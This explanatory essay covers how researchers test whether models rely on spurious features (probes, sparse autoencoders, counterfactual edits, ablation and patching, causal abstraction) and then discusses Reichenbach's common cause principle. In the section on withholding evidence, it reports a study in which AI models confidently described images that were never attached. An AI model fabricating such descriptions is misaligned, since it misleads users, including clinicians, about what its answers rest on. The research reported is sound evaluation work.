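The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no balanced data. A method based on concepts chosen in advance reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on the same task that are similar to or slightly better than those of Marks and colleagues' method, with fewer units and less computing time.

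The repair depends on a person to work out what a unit responds to and decide whether the task requires that feature. The examples that activate a unit most can be misleading about what it responds to. Deciding whether the task requires the feature is easy for gender but would be harder for a unit that responds to hospitals, since nurses often work in them and some professors do too. Marks and colleagues designed the method for unknown features, but they had created the gender correlation themselves. Their experiment therefore shows that a person can recognise and remove a spurious feature this way, but it is a weaker test of whether someone would discover one they had not thought of.

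A sparse autoencoder can also miss features. The autoencoders in this experiment failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity. A spurious feature in that remainder would have no unit to inspect.

### Comparison with plain probes

If sparse autoencoders isolate meaningful features, they should make it easier to read properties from a model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 tasks, such as detecting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. It compared ordinary probes, which use a model's activity directly, with probes that use a small number of autoencoder units.

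For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation examples and tested it on new ones. They first chose among five kinds of ordinary probe, then repeated the process with autoencoder probes included. They chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average score. It also did not meaningfully improve results when training examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong.

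The researchers expected autoencoder probes to perform better under distribution shift, since a probe based on meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental ones. On eight tasks with altered test data, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard probe.

These results do not contradict the repair of the profession classifier, because an ordinary probe can predict well without identifying features that a person can interpret and remove. But Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoder units to look for spurious correlations and found that simpler methods gave similar results, so the units can be useful even when they aren't necessary.

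### Probes can learn spurious features

A probe is a classifier, so it can rely on a spurious feature in its own training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read a person's profession from a network's activity, using biographies in which all the nurses are women. The probe could read gender instead and still score 100% on similar biographies. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network encodes profession.

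Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but it did poorly on sentences in another language. One of its eight autoencoder units responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the units by their apparent relevance to the task. Using only the top-ranked unit raised the probe's score on the sentences in the other language by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

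The improvement suggests that some of the other units were spurious, but it was small, so spurious units may explain only part of the failure. A unit that responds to living rooms in English may simply respond less in another language.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that spurious correlations remain hard for all such tools. They imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for every doctor is also active for every man. It could represent either, and finding out which requires examples missing from the data, such as a female doctor or a man with another job. The difference matters because a model that infers a doctor's gender from the profession is biased, while one that uses a gender stated in the text is not.

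The same problem applies to the data used to train an autoencoder. If gender and profession always occur together in those data, one unit may represent both, and removing it could have different effects on text where they don't. Lee and colleagues also cite a feature associated with refusing requests, which researchers identified in chat data but which failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, on whether claims based on them can be proven wrong, hold up in new conditions and predict new behaviour. No family met all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and part of their case against autoencoders comes from Kantamneni and colleagues' results.

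The profession classifier shows that the problem can sometimes be avoided. Gender and profession were inseparable in its training data, but the gender-related units came from an autoencoder trained separately on a general language model. That model had probably seen enough female professors and male nurses to represent gender and profession as distinct features. A feature that always occurs with another in the available data would be much harder to isolate.

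### Checking an untrained network

An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to find. In one demonstration, neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had deliberately not corrected for testing many locations at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems.

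A useful control is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. If the explanations are equally convincing, they are not evidence of anything the trained network has learned. Suppose a probe detects a hospital tag with 95% accuracy from a trained network's activity and with 94% accuracy from an untrained network's. The probe then succeeds mainly because the network passes on information from the image, which it can do without training.

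Some attribution methods can highlight a feature that the model ignores. Earlier research found that methods such as guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network, are insensitive to the weights in the upper layers, so their maps reveal little about what those layers have learned. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests with tags, guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map for spurious models on all three types of image, but it also came closest for normal models, which ignored the tag. A method that mostly traces sharp edges would produce this pattern.

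An untrained network also responds to some parts of an image more than others, so a map of its computation can be accurate. The untrained control tests only whether an explanation depends on training, and a method can pass it and still give the wrong explanation. For example, the neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation model might respond to doctors only after training, but the control would not show whether it represents doctors or men.

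*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this ambiguity is more fundamental than the error in the salmon study, which a standard statistical correction would have fixed. For common questions about neural networks, several explanations may fit even a complete record of the computation. The paper therefore recommends treating each explanation as a statistical and causal hypothesis.

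## How can one show that a model relies on a suspected feature?

Attribution maps and interpretable units suggest what a model might be using, but a correlation between a suspected feature and the output is not enough to confirm that the model uses it. Suppose a pneumonia detector responds only to the lungs, and flags 90% of films with pneumonia and 10% of films without it. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH in the X-ray study, so this detector would flag about 37% of the Mount Sinai films and 11% of the NIH films. Its output would correlate with the hospital even though it does not use the hospital to make its predictions.

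An intervention can distinguish a detector that responds only to the lungs from one that uses the hospital's marks on the film. If someone changes the marks and leaves the lungs alone, the first detector's output stays the same. Researchers can intervene on the input, which requires no access to the model's internals, or on the internal activity itself.

### Editing the input

A counterfactual edit changes one property of an input and keeps the rest the same. The average difference between the model's outputs on the two versions estimates how much the model relies on that property. UNMASK's rewritten sentences and the logos added to truck photographs were edits of this kind.

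Some edits to text change little besides the suspected feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of two names. One begins "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and the other "Then, John and Mary went to the store". Both continue "John gave a book to", so the right next word in both is "Mary". A model that repeated the first name would get the second prompt wrong. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in more than 99% of such prompts, so it does not depend on that shortcut.

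Images are harder to edit cleanly. Cutting a source tag out of a photograph leaves a blank rectangle, and a classifier might respond to the rectangle instead of the missing tag. Blanking an area of the same size elsewhere in the photograph is a useful control. Some properties cannot be edited alone. Changing a patient's apparent age on an X-ray, for example, means changing the bones, heart and lungs.

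A model may use a property even if changing that property doesn't change its answer. For example, GPT-2 Small completes both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that the model detects the repeated name, John, and passes on a signal about whether it came first or second in the opening pair. Later parts of the network use this signal to pick the other name. The signal differs between the two prompts but leads to "Mary" in both, so only a test of the internal activity would reveal that the model uses the order of the names.

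### Withholding the evidence

An input-removal test withholds the input that the task is about. If a model can answer questions about a picture without being given the picture, a high score on those questions is poor evidence that it uses pictures.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When also told to base their statements on the visual evidence, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The study had not yet been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, which gave the number of models as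 12.

When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer. A model's description of an image is therefore weak evidence that the image influenced its answer.

The researchers also ran standard tests of image understanding with and without the images. MicroVQA is about microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM about medicine and MMMU-Pro about academic subjects. The last column of the table covers only the questions, about a quarter of each test, that none of the three models answered correctly without the images.

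| Test | Model | Without images, % | With images, % | With images, remaining questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
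| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

Random guessing would score about 20% on the two medical and biological tests and 25% on MMMU-Pro. The questions and answer options therefore contain a lot of information, even in MMMU-Pro, whose designers had removed questions that text-only models could solve.

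Asadi and colleagues claim that, on every test, every model scored more points without images than it gained from them. But by their own figures, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them on MicroVQA (36.7 points gained) and MedXpertQA-MM (39.9 points gained). They also attribute to the text the accuracy that random guessing would achieve.

A high score without images shows that the text is often sufficient, but a model might still use the image when it has one. The last column is better evidence of whether it does. It covers only the questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone. On MMMU-Pro, the models answered about 70% of these correctly, which they could hardly have done without using the images. On MicroVQA, they did about as well as random guessing. However, questions that all three models got wrong from the text are probably harder than average,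 so the low scores do not prove that the models generally ignore microscope images.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions it outscored all the large models that had the images, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. A model can thus learn a spurious feature, the wording of such questions, instead of radiology.

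How one withholds the evidence also matters. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it was not told. Asking a model to guess can therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes of operation, but they did not examine its internal activity, and they acknowledge that this interpretation needs further tests.

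### Holding a confounder fixed

When researchers can't edit the suspected feature or remove it from the input, they can use a stratified test, which divides the examples into groups, or strata, within which the feature is constant. This test is mainly useful when the feature is a confounder, meaning that it correlates with the label and could account for the model's success.

Muhammad Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick applied this test to models that predict genetic changes in tumours from microscope images, and published the results in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. The study included more than 8,000 samples from patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. According to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, one target was a mutation in the gene BRAF. This mutation often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), a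 build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model could therefore predict the mutation from visible signs of MSI.

In an invented set of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI, and the BRAF mutation occurs in half of those 200 but in only 5% of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI, but detects it perfectly, would score 0.80 for predicting the mutation on the scale used in the pneumonia study. If the tumours were stratified by MSI, the model would score exactly 0.5 within each group, no better than guessing, because it would give every tumour in the group the same rating.

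In the real study, accuracy "fell substantially" within groups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers, though the announcement gives no figures. This suggests that the models relied partly on features that correlate with the mutations. They may also have learned some signal specific to the mutation, unless accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which would mean that they had learned little else.

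The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks. For some predictions, the models were just over 80% accurate, against about 75% for grade alone. The models therefore added little to what pathologists already knew. This closeness in accuracy doesn't show that the models used grade, since two predictors can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different tumours.

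Stratification is weaker evidence of reliance than a clean edit, because tumours in the same group can still differ in other correlated ways. The task may also be harder within a group. For example, high-grade cancers may resemble one another more than cancers in general do, which would lower the accuracy of even a model that used no shortcut.

### Ablation and patching

Tests on a model's internals change its activity while it processes an input. Ablation removes part of the activity, usually by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces part of it with activity from a different input.

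For instance, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which part of the model carries this information, researchers run it on the first sentence and save one part's activity. They then run it on the second sentence, replacing that part's activity with the saved activity. If the model now outputs "Paris", that part probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

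Makelov and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x and has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃,

so it simply returns the input.

| Input | Intervention | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Set h₁ to zero | 0, 0, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Set h₃ to zero | 5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
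| 1 | Copy h₁ from input 5 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Copy h₃ from input 5 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

A probe could read the input equally well from h₁ or h₃, but ablation and patching both show that the output depends only on h₃. Patching also shows that h₃ carries the value of the input, whereas ablation shows only that the output changes without h₃.

### Abnormal states and backup units

Ablation can put a network into a state it never normally enters. Suppose a unit's activity always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it. The result normally lies between −1 and 1, but setting the unit to zero produces −10. The output might then change drastically even if the unit carries nothing relevant to the task. Setting the unit to its average of 10 would remove any information it carries and keep its activity in the normal range. Patching also uses normal values, but it can combine values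 that never normally occur together.

Compensation causes the opposite error. Suppose the small network had a fourth unit that stayed at zero while h₃ was active but copied the input to the output when h₃ was zero. Ablating h₃ would then leave the output at 5, and a researcher might conclude that the network does not use h₃. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 research that found such backup behaviour in language models. One remedy is to hold the later units at their original values during the ablation. With the backup unit held at zero, ablating h₃ would again change the output to 0.

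### Dormant pathways

A patch can even produce exactly the expected output by a route that the network does not normally use. Networks often spread a feature over many units, so researchers patch directions that combine several units. In the small network, one such direction gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight. The sum of these two units is 5 for the input 5 and 1 for the input 1. Patching this direction from the input 5 into the input 1 therefore adds 2 to each unit, to raise the sum by 4. The activities become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

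The patch produces the same output as patching h₃, but leaves h₃ unchanged. It acts along a direction that combines h₁, which differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching along this direction uses the difference in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, and this changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ dormant and describe the result as an interpretability illusion.

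They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small with the prompts about Mary and John. They chose a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. They then trained a direction in it so that patching between the two name orders would make the model prefer the wrong name. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% would mean the model had no preference on average.

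| Patched activity | Reduction in preference, % | Answers switched to the wrong name, % |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Replacing the block's entire activity did not weaken the preference, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of it. Most of that effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part, which, like h₁, cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, as one would expect if the model used that direction.

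Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the same test would also label h₃ an illusion, even though h₃ is the one unit that the small network obviously uses. Copying the value of h₃ from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5. Copying only the part of the h₃ direction that influences the output gives 1.8.

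That figure depends on a choice of scale. The remaining part of the direction is shorter than the original, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. If its length is restored before patching, as Makelov and colleagues' definition requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the misleading combination of h₁ and h₂ then passes too, because only one direction in this network influences the output. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between faithful and dormant directions is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units would swap their roles. The example therefore illustrates the problem but cannot settle the dispute.

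Wu and colleagues also object that switching only 4.2% of the answers is no sign of a real finding, since patches in their own work on another model switch about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already answered that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer. On average, GPT-2 Small gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1 over the wrong one. Cutting the logarithm of those odds by 47% would still leave them at about 6 to 1, so a patch can have a large effect and switch few answers.

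The contrast between the block and the residual stream supports Makelov and colleagues' interpretation. They consider it implausible that the block instead carries the name order in two directions whose effects normally cancel, because the same pattern should appear in almost every block between two parts that communicate. Wu and colleagues are right that such directions are real properties of a network, but a patch shows reliance only if it works through a route the network uses on ordinary inputs. Patching the whole block and removing the disconnected part are useful checks of this.

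### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from single features to a hypothesis about the whole computation. Researchers write the hypothesis as a small causal model, match each of its variables to part of the network's activity, and check whether matching interventions have the same effects in the causal model and the network.

Suppose a network receives four symbols and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The hypothesis is that it first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. For the input A A B C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". For A B C C, the first pair does not match. If one copies that value into the causal model for A A B C, neither pair matches and the answer becomes "yes". Researchers then copy the corresponding activity from the network's run on A B C C into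 its run on A A B C and check whether its answer changes in the same way.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network and the causal model agree. Wu and colleagues take a score of 100% to show that the causal model faithfully explains the network under the interventions tested.

A variable may not have neurons of its own, so researchers train a map that rewrites the activity in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates, then convert the result back to the original coordinates. The map is usually linear, roughly a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

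Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Some activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
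- The network has enough units in the right order to match the variables of the algorithm.

The proof relies on the fact that the activity still identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore look up the answer the algorithm would give after each swap and put the network into a state that produces it. Because the map itself encodes the algorithm's answers, the match is not evidence of how the network computes.

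Experiments showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs, a flexible map reached more than 80% on a network with random weights. On the task with two names, it reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models and also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned that task. One hypothesis about the pairs stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small.

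The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. With linear maps, the match between the pairs task and its algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps. A researcher using linear maps might conclude that the network no longer encoded the variable by the third layer, when it may only have encoded it in another form.

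Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network encodes its features linearly, which some networks do not. For the largest Pythia model tested, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which makes it look more informative than the flexible map. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring the linear map, and it sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

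Researchers can also test the maps on new inputs. The flexible maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names but failed on names that were not in their training data. A high score is therefore much better evidence if researchers fix the type of map in advance, test it on substantially different inputs and get a low score on an untrained network.

### Explaining the model

A successful intervention explains what the model does, but not how its features are related in the world. Suppose someone edits a tissue image to show the signs of MSI, and the predicted probability of a BRAF mutation rises. The edit changed the image but nothing in the patient's tumour. The result would be the same whether the mutation causes MSI, MSI causes the mutation or a third factor causes both.

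## When does a correlation point to a common cause?

According to Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle (*The Direction of Time*, 1956), every correlation, including the one between the BRAF mutation and MSI, comes from one thing causing the other or from a common cause. If the principle is true, correlations are evidence of causal connections even where nobody can do an experiment.

### The four conditions

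Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would if independent, so that p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists four conditions that a common cause C must meet, in addition to occurring before A and B. In these conditions, the vertical bar means "given".

1. p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)
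2. p(A and B | not C) = p(A | not C) × p(B | not C)
3. p(A | C) > p(A | not C)
4. p(B | C) > p(B | not C)

The first two conditions mean that C and its absence each screen off A from B. Once someone knows whether C occurred, learning about A reveals nothing more about B. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the pressure drops, a storm is just as likely whether or not the barometer works. The other two conditions mean that C makes both A and B more probable.

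The four conditions together imply the correlation, because the first two lead to

p(A and B) − p(A) × p(B) = p(C) × p(not C) × [p(A | C) − p(A | not C)] × [p(B | C) − p(B | not C)],

and the last two make both brackets positive. A common cause therefore explains a correlation by deriving it from two separate effects, that of C on A and that of C on B.

It can take more than one common cause to explain a correlation. Frank Arntzenius, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, imagines two commuters who don't know each other. Both usually take the 8 a.m. train, but they dislike full trains and like dining cars. Their choices still correlate on mornings when the train is full, because whether it has a dining car also influences both of them. The correlation disappears only when both factors are held fixed. Later versions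 of the principle therefore allow a set of common causes, each with any number of possible values.

### The theatre troupe

In one of Reichenbach's examples, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe sometimes fall ill on the same night. They usually eat together, and the food is occasionally tainted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and that each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on the others. The table shows what to expect over 1,000 nights.

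| Food | Nights | Leading man ill | Leading lady ill | Both ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Good | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| All nights | 1,000 | 170 | 170 | 73 |

Each actor is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17²), but both are actually ill on 7.3%. Learning that the leading man is ill raises the probability that the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43% for someone who doesn't know whether the food was tainted, but makes no difference for someone who does.

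Suppose both actors are ill tonight. Of the 73 nights when this happens, 64 involve tainted food, so the probability that tonight's food was tainted is 88%. On the other nine nights, the two illnesses are a coincidence. The principle therefore supports the conclusion that something causes the pattern of shared illness, but not that this cause made both actors ill on any particular night.

Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes Reichenbach's informal statement, which ignores this distinction: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." How likely a common cause is in a single case depends on the probabilities involved. If the food were tainted on only 1% of nights, both actors would be ill on 1.6% of nights, still more than the 1.1% expected by chance. But tainted food would be present on only 39% of the nights when both were ill, so most of the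 shared illnesses would be coincidences.

### Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who first published it in 1987. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the past two centuries. Nobody thinks either caused the other, and a common cause is implausible.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
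|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are above their averages in years 5 to 8 and below them in years 1 to 4. They are therefore above average together half of the time, whereas two statistically independent quantities, each above average half of the time, would be above average together only a quarter of the time. Sober (2001), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, argues that the same thing happens whenever two causally independent quantities keep rising. Yule had described such nonsense correlations in 1926, but Sober used them against Reichenbach's principle of the common cause. A longer record would show the same correlation if both quantities kept rising.

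Kevin Hoover replied in 2003 that the principle concerns probabilities, whereas Sober's figures show only an association in a sample. Suppose we draw balls from an urn of black and white balls. The share of black balls drawn is a good estimate of the share in the urn if the urn stays the same and each draw is independent of the last. Neither condition holds for sea levels, because each year's level is close to the previous year's and the average is rising. The eight years are therefore not eight draws from one urn, and both quantities being high in half of them does not establish that any underlying probability is one half.

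The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply may exclude too much. An actor who is ill tonight is more likely to be ill tomorrow, and one who has recovered may be immune for a while. If the principle applied only to independent observations, it would not cover the theatre troupe or many of the other examples that make it plausible.

A narrower restriction would avoid part of this problem. The actors' illnesses depend on what happened on recent nights, but each actor's rate of illness could still be stable in the long run, and the frequencies over many seasons would then approach the true probabilities. The price of bread has no stable long-run average. Excluding only quantities that drift like this would keep the troupe case and rule out Sober's example. However, incomes, temperatures and many other quantities whose causes people want to know also drift. If two such quantities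 both rise every year, learning that one rose gives no information about the other. One can instead remove the trend first and check whether unusually large rises in one coincide with unusually large rises in the other.

Daniel Steel disputed in 2003 that the correlation is only in the sample. He argued that mixing data from two distant periods can produce a genuine correlation, even if sea levels and bread prices are independent within each period. Pearson had described the same effect for mixed populations. Steel concluded that Sober's example does refute the principle as Reichenbach stated it.

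San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, agrees that the correlation can be genuine but thinks it needs no causal explanation. Suppose someone picks one of the eight years at random. Both quantities are above average in every year of the later half and below average in every year of the earlier half, so whether the year falls in the later half screens them off from each other and meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions. But being a late year does not seem like something that raises the sea or the price of bread. San Pedro therefore calls the correlation "purely formal", a product of how the data are modelled.

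Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved in 1999 that the probability model for any correlation can be extended to include an event that meets Reichenbach's four conditions for a common cause. No correlation can therefore refute the common cause principle by those conditions alone, because a defender can always suppose that the common cause is hidden. Since such a screening factor can always be added, its mathematical existence is no evidence of a real cause. The factor also needs a physical interpretation and some independent reason to think that it affects both quantities.

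Another reply considers how the numbers are produced. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) notes that the correlation is between two features of the same year, whereas the laws at work connect each year's bread price to the previous year's, and each year's sea level to the previous year's. Arntzenius similarly points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this year's bread price is independent of the sea level once last year's price is known. Sober's example would therefore not refute a principle about how quantities change from one time to the next, but such a principle would not justify inferring a common cause from the raw correlation.

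At most, these replies save a restricted version of the principle. In *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, Reiss (2007) finds problems with attempts to explain the example away and with the claim that it makes no difference in practice. He proposes an alternative version of the principle. Sober gives up the principle as a claim about the world but keeps part of it as a guide to evidence. On his view, we should compare how probable the observations are with a common cause and without one.

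### Cartwright's factory

Nancy Cartwright's example, unlike Sober's, has a common cause, but that cause does not screen off its effects from each other. *Rabbit Hunting* (Glymour, 1999) quotes a version in which a city buys a chemical for its sewage plant from one of two factories. One of them, Cheap-but-Dirty, uses an inherently random process that produces the chemical on 80% of the days the factory operates. Whenever it produces the chemical, it also releases a pollutant.

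On days when Cheap-but-Dirty operates, the chemical and the pollutant each occur with a probability of 0.8, and neither occurs without the other. The probability that both occur is therefore also 0.8. If the factory's operation screened them off from each other, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two remain perfectly correlated when their common cause is held fixed, even though neither causes the other.

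Cartwright uses a legal dispute to show what could go wrong. The city is deciding which factory to sue, and Cheap-but-Dirty blames the sewage plant's use of the chemical. Its managers argue that if the factory were the common cause, the correlation between the chemical and the pollution would disappear once one took into account which factory was operating. The correlation remains, so they conclude that the chemical must cause the pollution. A court that accepted Reichenbach's conditions could not answer this argument, even though its conclusion is false in the story.

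The example depends on randomness. If the factory's state in the morning determined everything that happened during the day, fixing that state would make the chemical and the pollutant each either certain or impossible, and no correlation would remain. But when a cause acts by chance, its effects need not be independent of each other, even once the cause is fixed. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright concludes that screening off may suit many deterministic models but does not hold in general for causes that act probabilistically.

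Glymour objects that nobody has found such a factory. In a real one, there would presumably be a step between switching on the equipment and releasing the products, such as a reaction that either starts or fails to start, and that step would screen off the chemical from the pollutant. He challenges critics to build a counterexample from light bulbs, batteries or household chemicals while taking all the causes into account. Apparent counterexamples are easy to produce by leaving out a common cause, merging several values of a variable into one, mixing different kinds of system or selecting the sample by a shared effect. Glymour accepts that genuine ones may exist but says they are "not ready to hand".

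This objection succeeds if the principle is supposed to be part of the meaning of "cause", because a factory that we can coherently imagine is then enough to refute it. But an imaginary factory cannot refute a generalisation about how the world works. Glymour defends the principle as a generalisation of this kind, and only for systems larger than atoms.

Quantum physics provides a more serious case. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles correlate even when the particles are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. As Papineau recounts, John Bell proved in 1964 that no state of the particles' source could screen off the correlations that quantum theory predicts, and Alain Aspect's experiments in the early 1980s confirmed those predictions. The proof makes some assumptions that experiments cannot test separately, for example that the hidden state has no connection with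 the experimenters' choice of what to measure. Someone who rejects one of them can keep the principle, but such assumptions are hard to give up.

### Events that overlap

Some correlations need no causal explanation because the two events are partly the same event. Suppose a dart lands at random on a board. Region A covers 10% of the board and lies entirely inside region B, which covers 30%. The dart lands in both regions with probability 0.1, compared with 0.03 if the two events were independent. The throw causes both events, but if its outcome is random, holding the throw fixed leaves the correlation unchanged.

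*The Common Cause Principle* (Arntzenius 1992) describes a list of paired observations in which one value is always 1 when the other is 0. The first value records whether a particle is in the left half of a box, and the second records whether it is in the right half. Nobody who knew this would look for an earlier cause of the correlation, however striking it looked in the list. Pearson's ratios of bone lengths are a similar case, because both ratios are defined using the length of the same third bone.

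The obvious solution is to apply the principle only to distinct events. The philosopher David Lewis needed a similar restriction for his theory of causation. Someone who had not typed "Lew" would not have typed "Lewis", but typing the first three letters does not cause typing the word, because it is part of typing the word. Lewis's restriction excludes pairs of events where one implies the other or contains it in space and time.

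That handles the dartboard, but not two regions that overlap almost completely without either containing the other. Also excluding large overlaps in probability would rule out the correlations that the principle is meant to explain, because any two correlated events, including the illnesses of the two actors, can be drawn as overlapping regions in a diagram where area stands for probability. The overlap that matters is between the events themselves, and nobody has found a general definition of it.

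Ordinary causal explanations can also depend on correlations that have no common cause. In Arntzenius's example, aeroplanes take longer to take off on days when washing near the airport takes longer to dry. High humidity explains both, but only if the air is humid over the runway and the gardens at the same time. Those two humidities correlate because the air in neighbouring places tends towards the same state, and there may be no earlier event that screens them off from each other.

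### The causal Markov condition

The causal Markov condition, the modern successor to Reichenbach's principle, extends it from single pairs of events to a whole network of causes. Researchers draw a graph without loops, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Under the condition, once the values of a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of every other variable in the graph except its own effects.

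In the theatre troupe example, arrows run from the food to each actor's illness. Suppose we add an arrow from the leading man's illness to his understudy's appearance. Once we know whether the leading man is ill, knowing the state of the food or the leading lady's health doesn't help us predict whether the understudy will appear. The condition thus covers chains of causes as well as common causes.

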